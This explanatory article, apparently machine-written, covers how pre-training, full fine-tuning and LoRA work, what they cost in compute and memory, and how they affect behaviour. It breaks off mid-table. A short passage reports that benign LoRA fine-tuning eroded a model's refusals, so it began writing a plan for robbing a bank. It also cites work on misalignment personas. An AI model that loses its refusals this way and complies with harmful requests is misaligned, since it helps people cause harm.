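# Pre-training, full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA: how they work, what they cost and how they change model behaviour

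## What training changes in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its output depends on billions of numbers called weights, and training sets these weights. Developers first pre-train the network by having it repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous body of text. They then adapt it to a purpose by fine-tuning it on a much smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. QLoRA does the same but stores the original weights in a compressed, 4-bit form.

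People usually choose between these methods based on cost. It is harder to establish whether the choice also affects how the finished model behaves, for example how often it refuses harmful requests.

### Tokens, weights and the loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match words, but words in other languages break into more pieces. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In another example from the book, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". To generate text, a program picks one token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. It can draw the token at random according to the probabilities (sampling)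 or always take the most likely one (greedy decoding).

The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of weights. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which these matrices belong to two parts of each layer. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward part, or MLP, processes each position separately. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, nearly all of them entries in such matrices.

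Training needs a number for how bad a prediction was. The standard choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text continues with "all", at 0.44, the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. Had the model given "all" only 0.08, the loss would have been 2.53. Summed over a text with tokens $x_0$ to $x_T$, the loss is

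$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}; \theta)$$

where θ stands for all the weights together. (*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the same expression without the minus sign, as a quantity to maximise.) Nobody has to label the data, since the text itself supplies the right answer at every position.

### The gradient step and the learning rate

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. A training step moves each weight against its slope,

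$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

and the factor η is the learning rate. A toy case with a single weight $w$ and the loss $(w-3)^2$ shows why it matters. At $w = 1$ the loss is 4 and the slope is −4. A learning rate of 0.1 moves $w$ to 1.4 and cuts the loss to 2.56. A learning rate of 0.001 moves it to 1.004, and well over a thousand such steps would go by before $w$ came close to 3. A learning rate of 1.1 throws $w$ past the target to 5.4, where the loss is 5.76, worse than at the start.

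Real training runs average the gradient over a batch of text and pass it through an optimizer, commonly Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size. As a result, each trained parameter moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, however large or small its gradient is (Thinking Machines, 2025, *LoRA Without Regret*). The learning rate and the number of steps therefore largely determine how far training can move a model from its starting point.

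Learning rates vary widely. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, pre-trained a 7-billion-parameter model at a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) reports a late fine-tuning stage at 5 × 10⁻⁷, 600 times lower. The best rate also depends on the method. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses the same rate for both puts at least one of them at a disadvantage.

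### From a base model to a chat model

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example of the usual training sequence because its developers published every stage. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. A shorter "midtraining" stage followed, on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text and task data. The next stage trained the model on long documents to increase how much text it can take in at once. These stages produced a base model. Post-training then turned it into a model that answers users, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training and reinforcement learning (RL), in that order. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same sequence, starting with 7.1 trillion tokens of pre-training.

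A base model continues text, while a chat model responds to it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. It supplied George W. Bush, then rambled about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model of the same size, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The rambling continuation is not an error under the next-token loss, because many web pages run on like that. Early GPT models also continued instructions instead of following them. When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, one replied that the small dog crossed the road.

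SFT fixes most of this while still training the model to minimise next-token loss. Developers collect pairs of requests and good responses, and usually count the loss only on the response tokens. A chat template puts markers around each turn to show where the user's text ends and the assistant's begins. Many SFT datasets also contain refusals. Jurafsky and Martin print an example in which the user asks how to obtain someone's social security number and the response declines on legal and ethical grounds.

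Preference training uses two responses to the same request, one marked as better. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, a parent asks the model to pose as them and chat with their daughter, who is home alone. The preferred response declines and suggests a babysitter, while the other asks for the girl's name. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict such judgments, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. The preferred response can still be poor. Jurafsky and Martin show one that gets the definition of a smoothie wrong, and remark that such data seem to help anyway.

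RL, more generally, has no target text at all. The model generates its own answers, something scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a reward model or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of the result. With $q$ for a question, $a$ for its correct answer, $o$ for the model's output and $r$ for the score, *Reinforcement Pre-Training* writes the objective as

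$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim \mathcal{D},\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[\,r(o,a)\,]$$

which is the average score over questions from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and over the answers that the model $\pi_\theta$ tends to give. In a common version the program samples several answers to each question and subtracts their mean score. If one answer in four is right, the scores 1, 0, 0, 0 become 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25. The gradient step then raises the probability of every token in the right answer and lowers it for the tokens of the other three.

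These stages can overlap, and some can be skipped. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in midtraining, so their base model was trained on chat-like text before any SFT. They also ran RL on the base model without SFT, to study how the pre-training data affect RL.

Researchers disagree about how much a model changes after pre-training. *LIMA* proposed that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pre-training, while later training mostly teaches it which format to use in its answers. Lambert thinks this is wrong as a general claim, because RL on mathematics problems can lead a base model to write long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests. But he expects something close to it to hold for light post-training. One of his examples is a small model, OLMoE Instruct, whose average benchmark score rose from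 35 to 48 when its developers redid little besides the post-training. That is a large gain, but an average score doesn't show whether the post-training taught the model new abilities or only brought out ones it already had. If light fine-tuning mostly brings out existing abilities, a small change to the weights might be enough to do this.

### Objective and parameters are separate choices

SFT and RL are objectives, which define what a gradient step is meant to improve, while full fine-tuning and LoRA determine which parameters the step can change. Any objective that yields a gradient can train either the full set of weights or an adapter, the small set of extra matrices that LoRA adds. LoRA is therefore not an alternative to SFT, although discussions often treat it as one.

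*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* describes the training of two IBM base models and distinguishes the training method from the choice of parameters to update. The first stage uses SFT on 4.4 million examples and updates all parameters. Five stages of RL and one of DPO follow. Thinking Machines trained models with SFT on instruction and reasoning data and with RL on mathematics problems, using full fine-tuning and LoRA for both.

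The distinction matters when interpreting results. Suppose one laboratory fine-tunes a model with LoRA on written answers, another trains all the weights of the same model with RL, and only the first model stops refusing harmful requests. The cause could be the adapter, the objective, or the training data, since only the first model was given answers to copy.

### The rank of a matrix

The "low-rank" in LoRA's name refers to a property of matrices that a small example can show. Multiply a column of three numbers by a row of three numbers:

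$$
\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\3\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\4&0&2\\6&0&3\end{pmatrix}
$$

The result has nine entries, but six numbers fix all of them, and every row is a multiple of (2, 0, 1). A matrix like this has rank 1. The rank is the number of independent directions among the rows or, equivalently, among the columns. Adding a second column-times-row product generally gives rank 2:

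$$
\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\4&0&2\\6&0&3\end{pmatrix}
+
\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\5&1&3\\6&0&3\end{pmatrix}
$$

A 3 by 3 matrix can have rank 3 at most.

A matrix's rank limits the outputs it can produce. The rank-1 matrix above turns (1, 1, 1) into (3, 6, 9), which is three times its column, and turns (1, 5, −2) into zero. Every output lies on the line through zero and (1, 2, 3), and the input determines only where on that line it falls. If training adds a rank-1 correction to a weight matrix, the correction can shift the matrix's output along only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input. The shift can still be large, because multiplying the column by 1,000 leaves the rank at 1.

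A low-rank correction saves few numbers for a 3 by 3 matrix but many for a large one. As the machine-learning writer Raschka explains, a correction of rank $r$ to a matrix with $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns takes $r(d_{in}+d_{out})$ numbers instead of $d_{in} \times d_{out}$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 16 takes 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the full matrix's 16.8 million or so.

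### What "behaviour" means and how researchers measure it

Behaviour here means what a model tends to write in response to a given kind of input. It includes whether the model refuses requests such as one for help with a crime, whether it is honest, and its style, meaning tone, length and formatting. It also includes broad misbehaviour, which means harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Researchers measure these behaviours by giving the model a fixed set of prompts and having people or other language models judge its answers, because the behaviours cannot be read directly from the weights.

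*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the procedure. The researchers gave each model 288 harmful requests and used greedy decoding to generate answers of at most 128 tokens. Two language models from different families then labelled every answer as a refusal, a deflection (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance or incoherent text. Harmful compliance is the share of requests whose answers were labelled as compliance. The two labelling models agreed on whether an answer complied for 98.7% of the answers from LoRA-trained models.

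Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses a request for instructions for robbing a bank. After 200 LoRA steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions and answers, it begins to write a numbered plan. If the original model is instead trained for equally long on school arithmetic problems, it still refuses.

Measurements of harmful compliance after fine-tuning are noisier than they look. When Cao and colleagues repeated a fine-tuning run, changing only the random seed, harmful compliance typically moved by about 5 percentage points, and in one case by 26. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, probably adds to this variation. If the first token of a refusal has probability 0.51 and the first token of a compliant answer has 0.49, a tiny change in the weights can turn the refusal into a compliant answer.

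The loss is a steadier measure than scored answers, which is why Thinking Machines used it in their SFT experiments. But the loss on a set of ordinary instructions is almost no guide to refusals, which depend on a few tokens after an unusual kind of request. Models trained with two different methods can reach the same loss and still behave differently.

### What each method updates

Pre-training starts from random weights and updates all of them. Full fine-tuning also updates all the weights, but starts from their values after earlier training. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, for each weight matrix $W$ it adapts, adding their product to $W$. Matrices without such a pair stay unchanged. QLoRA trains the same thin matrices but stores the frozen weights as 4-bit approximations, so the model differs slightly from the original before the first training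 step.

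## Pre-training and full fine-tuning: the same update at different scales

Pre-training and full fine-tuning use the same training loop, which updates every weight at each gradient step. They differ in the starting weights, the training text, and the size and number of steps. For Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, pre-training takes over a million times as much computation as a small fine-tune.

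### One AdamW step

Most developers use AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, call it the current workhorse of language-model training. Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the batch goes through the layers in order and each weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into an output $y = Wx$. The program then computes the loss. It also keeps the intermediate vectors, called activations, for use later in the step.

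The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse. At each matrix $W$, it starts with $\bar{y}$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. It computes $W^T\bar{y}$, the gradient with respect to the matrix's input, and passes this to the previous layer. It also computes $\bar{y}x^T$, which has the same shape as $W$ and holds one slope for each weight. Averaging these slopes over the batch gives the gradient $g_t$ at step $t$.

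AdamW doesn't apply the gradient directly. It keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, the paper that introduced AdamW, set $\beta_1$ to 0.9 and $\beta_2$ to 0.999. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first, so the optimizer divides them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ to get corrected values $\hat{m}_t$ and $\hat{v}_t$. It then updates the weight. In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives,

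$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat{m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\,\theta_t$$

where η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and λ sets the strength of weight decay, a steady pull towards zero.

If a weight's gradient at the first step is 0.02, the averages are 0.002 and 0.0000004, and the corrections turn them into 0.02 and 0.0004. Dividing 0.02 by the square root of 0.0004 gives 1, so the weight moves by the learning rate. A gradient of 0.0002 would have moved it just as far. If the second batch then gives a gradient of −0.02, the corrected averages become about −0.001 and 0.0004, and the weight moves back by only 5% of the learning rate. A weight whose gradient keeps the same sign therefore moves by nearly the full learning rate at each step, while one whose gradient changes sign from batch to batch hardly moves.

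AdamW differs from earlier versions of Adam in how it applies weight decay. Those versions added the pull towards zero to the gradient, and the division by $\sqrt{\hat{v}_t}$ then weakened it for weights with large gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter applied the decay separately, so that every weight shrinks at the same rate, and reported a 15% relative improvement in test error on image classification. For language models a typical λ is 0.1. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, a weight with no gradient would halve in about 23,000 steps, which is a small part of a pre-training run. Over 750 fine-tuning steps at 2 × 10⁻⁵ it would shrink by 0.15%, so weight decay hardly matters in a short fine-tune.

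Some developers now pre-train with a second optimizer alongside AdamW. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes adding Muon, which computes each update for a whole weight matrix instead of weight by weight. Fine-tuning such a model with AdamW alone does not use quite the same algorithm as pre-training, and this may increase forgetting. In experiments on the small model GPT-2, Liu and colleagues found that fully fine-tuned models forgot less, for the same amount learned, when fine-tuning used the optimizer from pre-training.

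### Step size and length

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives settings for the pre-training and SFT of Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. On a much smaller scale, Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding examples (*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, 2026).

| | Llama 3 405B, initial pre-training | Llama 3 405B, SFT | Qwen2.5-32B, full fine-tune |
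|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Pre-trained | Pre-trained |
| Data | 15.6 trillion tokens | Human-written prompts, mostly model-written answers | 6,000 coding examples |
| Peak learning rate | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Steps | 1,200,000 | 8,500 to 9,000 | 750 |

Learning rates usually change during pre-training. For the 405B model, the rate rose from zero over the first 8,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve to 8 × 10⁻⁷. The slow start keeps steps small while the running averages are based on only a few gradients. The batch size also grew, from 4 million tokens to 16 million. Fine-tuning then used one-eighth of the peak pre-training rate, which was still about twelve times the final pre-training rate, so the rate went back up when fine-tuning began.

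Adam moves each weight by at most about the learning rate in each step, so the sum of the learning rates over all steps is a rough upper limit on how far any weight can move. This limit is about 48 for the pre-training schedule, 0.09 for 9,000 steps of SFT, and at most 0.015 for the Qwen fine-tune. Real weights move much less because steps in opposite directions cancel. Meta also repeated its fine-tuning over six rounds, but the limit for one round of SFT is about 500 times smaller than for pre-training. This difference explains how a fine-tuned model can keep most of what it learned in pre-training even though every weight was free to change.

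### Six operations per weight per token

The matrix products in the forward and backward passes account for nearly all the computation. For a matrix with $N$ weights, Thinking Machines count $N$ multiply-adds for $Wx$, $N$ for $W^T\bar{y}$ and $N$ for $\bar{y}x^T$. (LoRA avoids most of the work of computing $\bar{y}x^T$.) A multiply-add is two operations, which makes six per weight for each token. The total for a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens is therefore

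$$C \approx 6ND$$

an estimate that goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). It omits the part of attention that depends on the length of the text, so it is too low for training on very long documents.

Meta's paper gives a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, and the model card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* lists "15T+". Pre-training the 8B model therefore took roughly

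$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

operations, the figure that *ÜberWeb* (2026) also lists for this model size and token count. The formula works well for the 405B model too: it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, exactly what Meta reports.

Fine-tuning the 8B model on 10 million tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷, or 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is 1.5 million times fewer than pre-training it. Ten million tokens is a realistic size, equal to about 12,000 examples at the 846-token average of Meta's own SFT data. Prompt tokens take as much computation to process as response tokens, although they don't count towards the loss.

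Meta's model card reports that pre-training the 8B model took 1.46 million hours on H100 GPUs, equivalent to 167 years on a single H100. At the same average speed, the fine-tune would take just under one GPU-hour. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes a GPU that rents for $1.50 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, which comes to about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ dollars per operation. At that price, the pre-training costs about $2.4 million and the fine-tune about $1.60.

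The $1.60 is a lower bound. It covers one pass over the data with settings that work the first time, and it assumes the GPU has enough memory to run at full utilization. For full fine-tuning, memory is usually the harder constraint.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight takes up 16 GB and fits on a single H100, which has 80 GB. Training it takes much more. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, added up what Adam needs under mixed precision, a common recipe that does the matrix products with 16-bit numbers and the weight update with 32-bit ones. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same account:

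| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Master copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 64 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB |

The 32-bit master copy keeps small updates from being lost to rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If a fine-tuning step adds 0.00002 to a weight of 0.02, the result rounds back to 0.02, and even a thousand such steps would leave the weight unchanged. The 32-bit copy accumulates these steps until they are large enough to change the 16-bit weight. The copy matters more in fine-tuning than in pre-training because fine-tuning steps are smaller.

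Activations need memory beyond the 128 GB, and the amount depends on the batch size and the length of the texts. In an example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters has 3 GB of weights and a full training state of 24 GB, but a batch of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each adds roughly 60 GB of activations.

Recomputing activations brings the 60 GB down to about 8 GB. The program discards most activations during the forward pass and calculates them again when the backward pass needs them. This requires roughly 33% more computation, because repeating the forward pass adds two operations per weight to the original six.

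8-bit optimizers store each running average in 1 byte instead of 4, which lowers the total memory from 16 bytes per parameter to about 10, or 80 GB for the 8B model.

Sharding splits the training state between GPUs without changing the update. In ordinary data-parallel training, each GPU processes its own part of the batch but holds a full copy of the training state, so adding GPUs doesn't help a model fit. ZeRO, a method from Rajbhandari and colleagues, removes the duplicates in stages. With eight GPUs, splitting only the master copy and the running averages reduces the memory needed for the 8B model from 128 GB per GPU to 44 GB. Splitting the gradients as well reduces it to 30 GB, and splitting the weights too reduces it to 16 GB. Splitting the weights requires about 50% more communication, because each GPU must fetch the weights it doesn't hold.

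Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 32B model, the largest they could fully fine-tune on their hardware. At 16 bytes per parameter, it needs about 512 GB. They used fully sharded training on eight H100s with 640 GB in total, which by this estimate leaves only 16 GB per GPU for activations and everything else. Their LoRA runs on the same model used one GPU. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as generating text with the same model.

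Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so the compute and memory estimates count their parameters differently. *ÜberWeb* lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time. Its computation depends on the 13 billion, but full fine-tuning requires storing the training state for all 400 billion, which takes 6.4 TB at 16 bytes per parameter.

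### What documented training runs cost

Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. Pre-training, including midtraining and the long-context stage, took about 47 days, and post-training took nine. At $2 per GPU-hour, the full 56 days come to $2.75 million. For comparison, they quote $5.576 million for DeepSeek V3, an earlier and much larger model.

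Smaller runs cost far less. *EngGPT2* (2026) took about 250,000 GPU-hours, or €500,000 at €2 an hour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour, reports 20,000 GPU-hours for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, or $35,000 with post-training included. The cheapest example here is *Puro-2B* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter model that took about 22,500 hours on RTX 5090 consumer graphics cards and cost less than $5,090. GPU-hours on such different chips are not comparable, and the hourly prices range from about $0.23 to over $2.

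These figures mostly cover the runs that produced the models. Ettinger and colleagues note that they spent their 56 days applying a recipe they had already settled on, without any substantial new research ideas.

The share that goes to post-training also varies: it was under 2% of the GPU-hours for EngGPT2 but 16% of the days for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times to compare learning rates and other settings, and their post-training includes RL, which takes extra compute to generate answers. The million-fold gap in the Llama example is between pre-training and one small fine-tune. All of a developer's post-training together can take up a substantial part of the budget.

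Pre-training runs have grown. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports training on 45 trillion tokens, three times the Llama 3 corpus, in batches of 100.6 million tokens. One step at that batch size processes about ten times as much text as the entire 10-million-token fine-tune.

### Continued pre-training

Continued pre-training falls between pre-training and full fine-tuning. Developers train an existing model further on plain documents rather than on requests and responses. This usually updates every weight, as full fine-tuning does, but it keeps the pre-training objective, in which the loss counts every token. Developers use it to add a language or a specialist subject, or to help a model handle longer text.

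Meta used the term for the stage that raised Llama 3's context limit from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. For the 405B model, this stage took about 800 billion tokens and raised the limit in six steps. The developers left it until late in training because the computation in attention grows with the square of the text's length. They raised the limit again only after the model's scores on short texts had fully recovered, a sign that even this mild change of data could temporarily weaken existing abilities.

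*Alignment Pretraining* lists three stages that share a batch size of about 4.2 million tokens, which makes them easy to compare:

| | Tokens | Peak learning rate | Steps (tokens divided by batch size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 500 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 119,000 |
| Midtraining | 50 billion | 2.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 11,900 |
| Continued pre-training | 1 billion | 2.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 238 |

The learning rate had fallen to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ by the end of pre-training, and the later stages raised it again to three-quarters of its original peak, over ten times the rate in Drake and Eberstadt's fine-tune. But in such large batches, a billion tokens takes only 238 steps, and the rate falls to zero over those steps, so a weight can move at most about 0.027. In the 750 small steps of the Qwen fine-tune, a weight can move at most 0.015. By this measure, a billion tokens of continued pre-training and a fine-tune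 on 6,000 examples are close, although the larger pre-training batches give less noisy gradients, so fewer of the steps probably cancel out.

A little well-chosen text late in pre-training can still have a clear effect. Meta's developers added the training problems from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, while the learning rate was falling to zero at the end of pre-training. The 8B model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH. The 405B model barely improved, and the developers suggest that it could already reason well enough without such examples.

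The distinction between continued pre-training and full fine-tuning is partly a matter of naming. A company that trains all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on a billion tokens of legal documents could use either name. The job would take about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 100 times as many as the 10-million-token fine-tune and 1/15,000 of the original pre-training. With the same recipe, it would need the same 128 GB of memory before activations.

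## LoRA: training a small correction to frozen weights

Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B takes 128 GB of memory, most of which is needed only because every weight is changing. LoRA freezes the weights and trains a much smaller set of numbers, which reduces the total to about 17 GB before activations.

### Why a small correction might be enough

The idea grew out of experiments on how few numbers training has to adjust. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) introduced a way to measure this, and Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied it to pre-trained language models. For a model with $D$ weights, the program trains a short list of $d$ numbers and computes all the weights from them:

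$$\theta^{D} = \theta_0^{D} + P(\theta^{d})$$

Here $\theta_0^{D}$ is the pre-trained weights, and $P$ is a fixed random projection that turns the $d$ trained numbers into a change to all $D$ weights, with each number controlling one fixed, random pattern of changes. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of full fine-tuning's score. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of the answers right, the target is 76.5%.

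RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million parameters, reached the 90% target with 207 trained numbers on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. It needed 774 on QQP, a similar task that uses pairs of questions and has roughly 100 times as many training examples. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pre-trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks kept falling as pre-training went on. Larger models generally had lower intrinsic dimensions too. The 90% target is lenient for yes-or-no tasks, where guessing already gets about half the answers right. The results show that a tiny change can bring most of the benefit of fine-tuning, but not necessarily all of it.

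Fine-tuning in a random subspace still takes a lot of computation, because the program has to compute the gradient for every weight before reducing it to $d$ numbers. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) kept the idea of a small change but made it more practical. They hypothesised that the change to each weight matrix has a low rank, and they trained two thin matrices whose product is that change. Their hypothesis doesn't follow from the earlier result, because a change can take few numbers to describe without being low-rank. For example, a random pattern spread over all the weights usually has full rank.

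Hu and colleagues tested the hypothesis on several models, including GPT-3, the largest, with 175 billion parameters. On GPT-3, LoRA with 4.7 million trained parameters scored 73.4% on turning questions into database queries, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning, a difference within the noise. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, LoRA scored 91.7% and full fine-tuning 89.5%. When they applied LoRA to two of the attention matrices in each layer, rank hardly mattered, and rank 1 scored within 0.1 points of rank 64 on both tasks. These are narrow tasks, and Hu and colleagues didn't expect such low ranks to work everywhere. For example, they said retraining the whole model could certainly do better on a task in a language other than the one used for pre-training.

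LoRA became popular because of its savings on GPT-3. It cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB and, at rank 4 with two adapted matrices per layer, cut the file stored for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB. The 1.2 TB figure works out at about 7 bytes per parameter. With the usual mixed-precision recipe, which uses 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning would have taken 2.8 TB, and LoRA would have reduced memory eightfold.

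### One LoRA training step

For a weight matrix $W$ with $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, LoRA uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, $B$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $r$ columns, and α is a constant that the developer chooses. (Some papers swap the letters and write $AB$.) The program doesn't need to build $W'$ during training. It computes $Wx$ as before, multiplies the input by $A$ to get just $r$ numbers, multiplies these by $B$, and adds the scaled result:

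$$y = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$$

$A$ starts with small random numbers and $B$ with zeros. The product $BA$ is then zero, so the model behaves exactly as it did before LoRA. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a guide to a widely used fine-tuning library, gives the same starting point as the default. Starting both matrices at zero would also leave the model unchanged, but it could never learn, as the gradients show. With $\bar{y}$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the output,

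$$\bar{B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,\bar{y}\,(Ax)^T \qquad \bar{A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^T\bar{y}\,x^T$$

The gradient for $B$ contains $A$, and the gradient for $A$ contains $B$. If both are zero, so are both gradients.

A rank-1 example shows the first step. Let the input be (1, 2), let $A$ be the row (0.3, −0.1), and let α/r be 1. Then $Ax$ is 0.1. If $\bar{y}$ is (0.4, −0.2), the gradient for $B$ is (0.04, −0.02), and the gradient for $A$ is zero because $B$ is still zero. Adam's first step moves each entry of $B$ by the learning rate, in the direction opposite to its gradient. At a rate of 0.001, $B$ becomes (−0.001, 0.001), and the output for this input shifts by (−0.0001, 0.0001), which lowers the loss. Because $B$ is no longer zero, $A$ also gets a gradient from the second step on.

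The backward pass still goes through $W$, but the program computes no gradient for $W$ itself and never updates it.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes LoRA as compressing the gradient that full fine-tuning would use. If $A$ stays at its random starting values and only $B$ trains, with plain gradient steps, each step changes $W'$ by the full gradient multiplied by $A^TA$, up to a constant. This multiplication keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the $r$ input directions in $A$.

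This is a good approximation early in training, when $B$ is tiny and changes to $A$ barely affect the product $BA$. Thinking Machines point out that as $B$ grows, changes to $A$ begin to matter, so the same learning rate has a growing effect over a run. By the end of their longer runs, $B$ was larger than $A$, measured by how much each matrix can stretch a vector. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, derive that at high ranks nearly all the learning goes through $B$, with $A$ acting as a random projection. Their proof covers a fixed number of steps on a single example with a simplified optimizer, so it doesn't rule out a larger role for $A$ in long runs.

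### Why rank hardly affects early learning

The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ rank-1 matrices, each the product of one column of $B$ and one row of $A$. At the first step, Adam moves every column of $B$ so that its matrix changes the output in the direction that lowers the loss, and these changes add up. Without the factor $1/r$, an adapter of rank 256 would therefore change the output about 16 times as much in its first step as one of rank 16 with the same learning rate.

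Dividing by $r$ turns the sum of the pieces into an average. All the pieces start from the same random distribution, so the expected size of the average doesn't depend on the number of pieces. A higher rank only makes the average less noisy. In Thinking Machines' experiments, learning curves for different ranks were so close at the start that the researchers suspected a bug was preventing the rank setting from taking effect. The curves for ranks 16 and 256 slowly separated later, and the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

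Some software leaves out the $1/r$. Chen and colleagues calculate that the learning rate should then halve each time the rank goes up fourfold, and in their runs on Llama-3.2-1B the best rate fell with rank in this way. With the factor included, the best rate was roughly the same at every rank, although going slightly above it made training diverge. Raising the rank without the factor, at a fixed learning rate, affects both how much the adapter can hold and how fast its weights change.

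### Forty-two million parameters for an 8B model

Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has seven large matrices, four in attention and three in the MLP. An adapter of rank $r$ adds $r(d_{in}+d_{out})$ parameters to each.

| Matrix | Inputs | Outputs | Numbers for each unit of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
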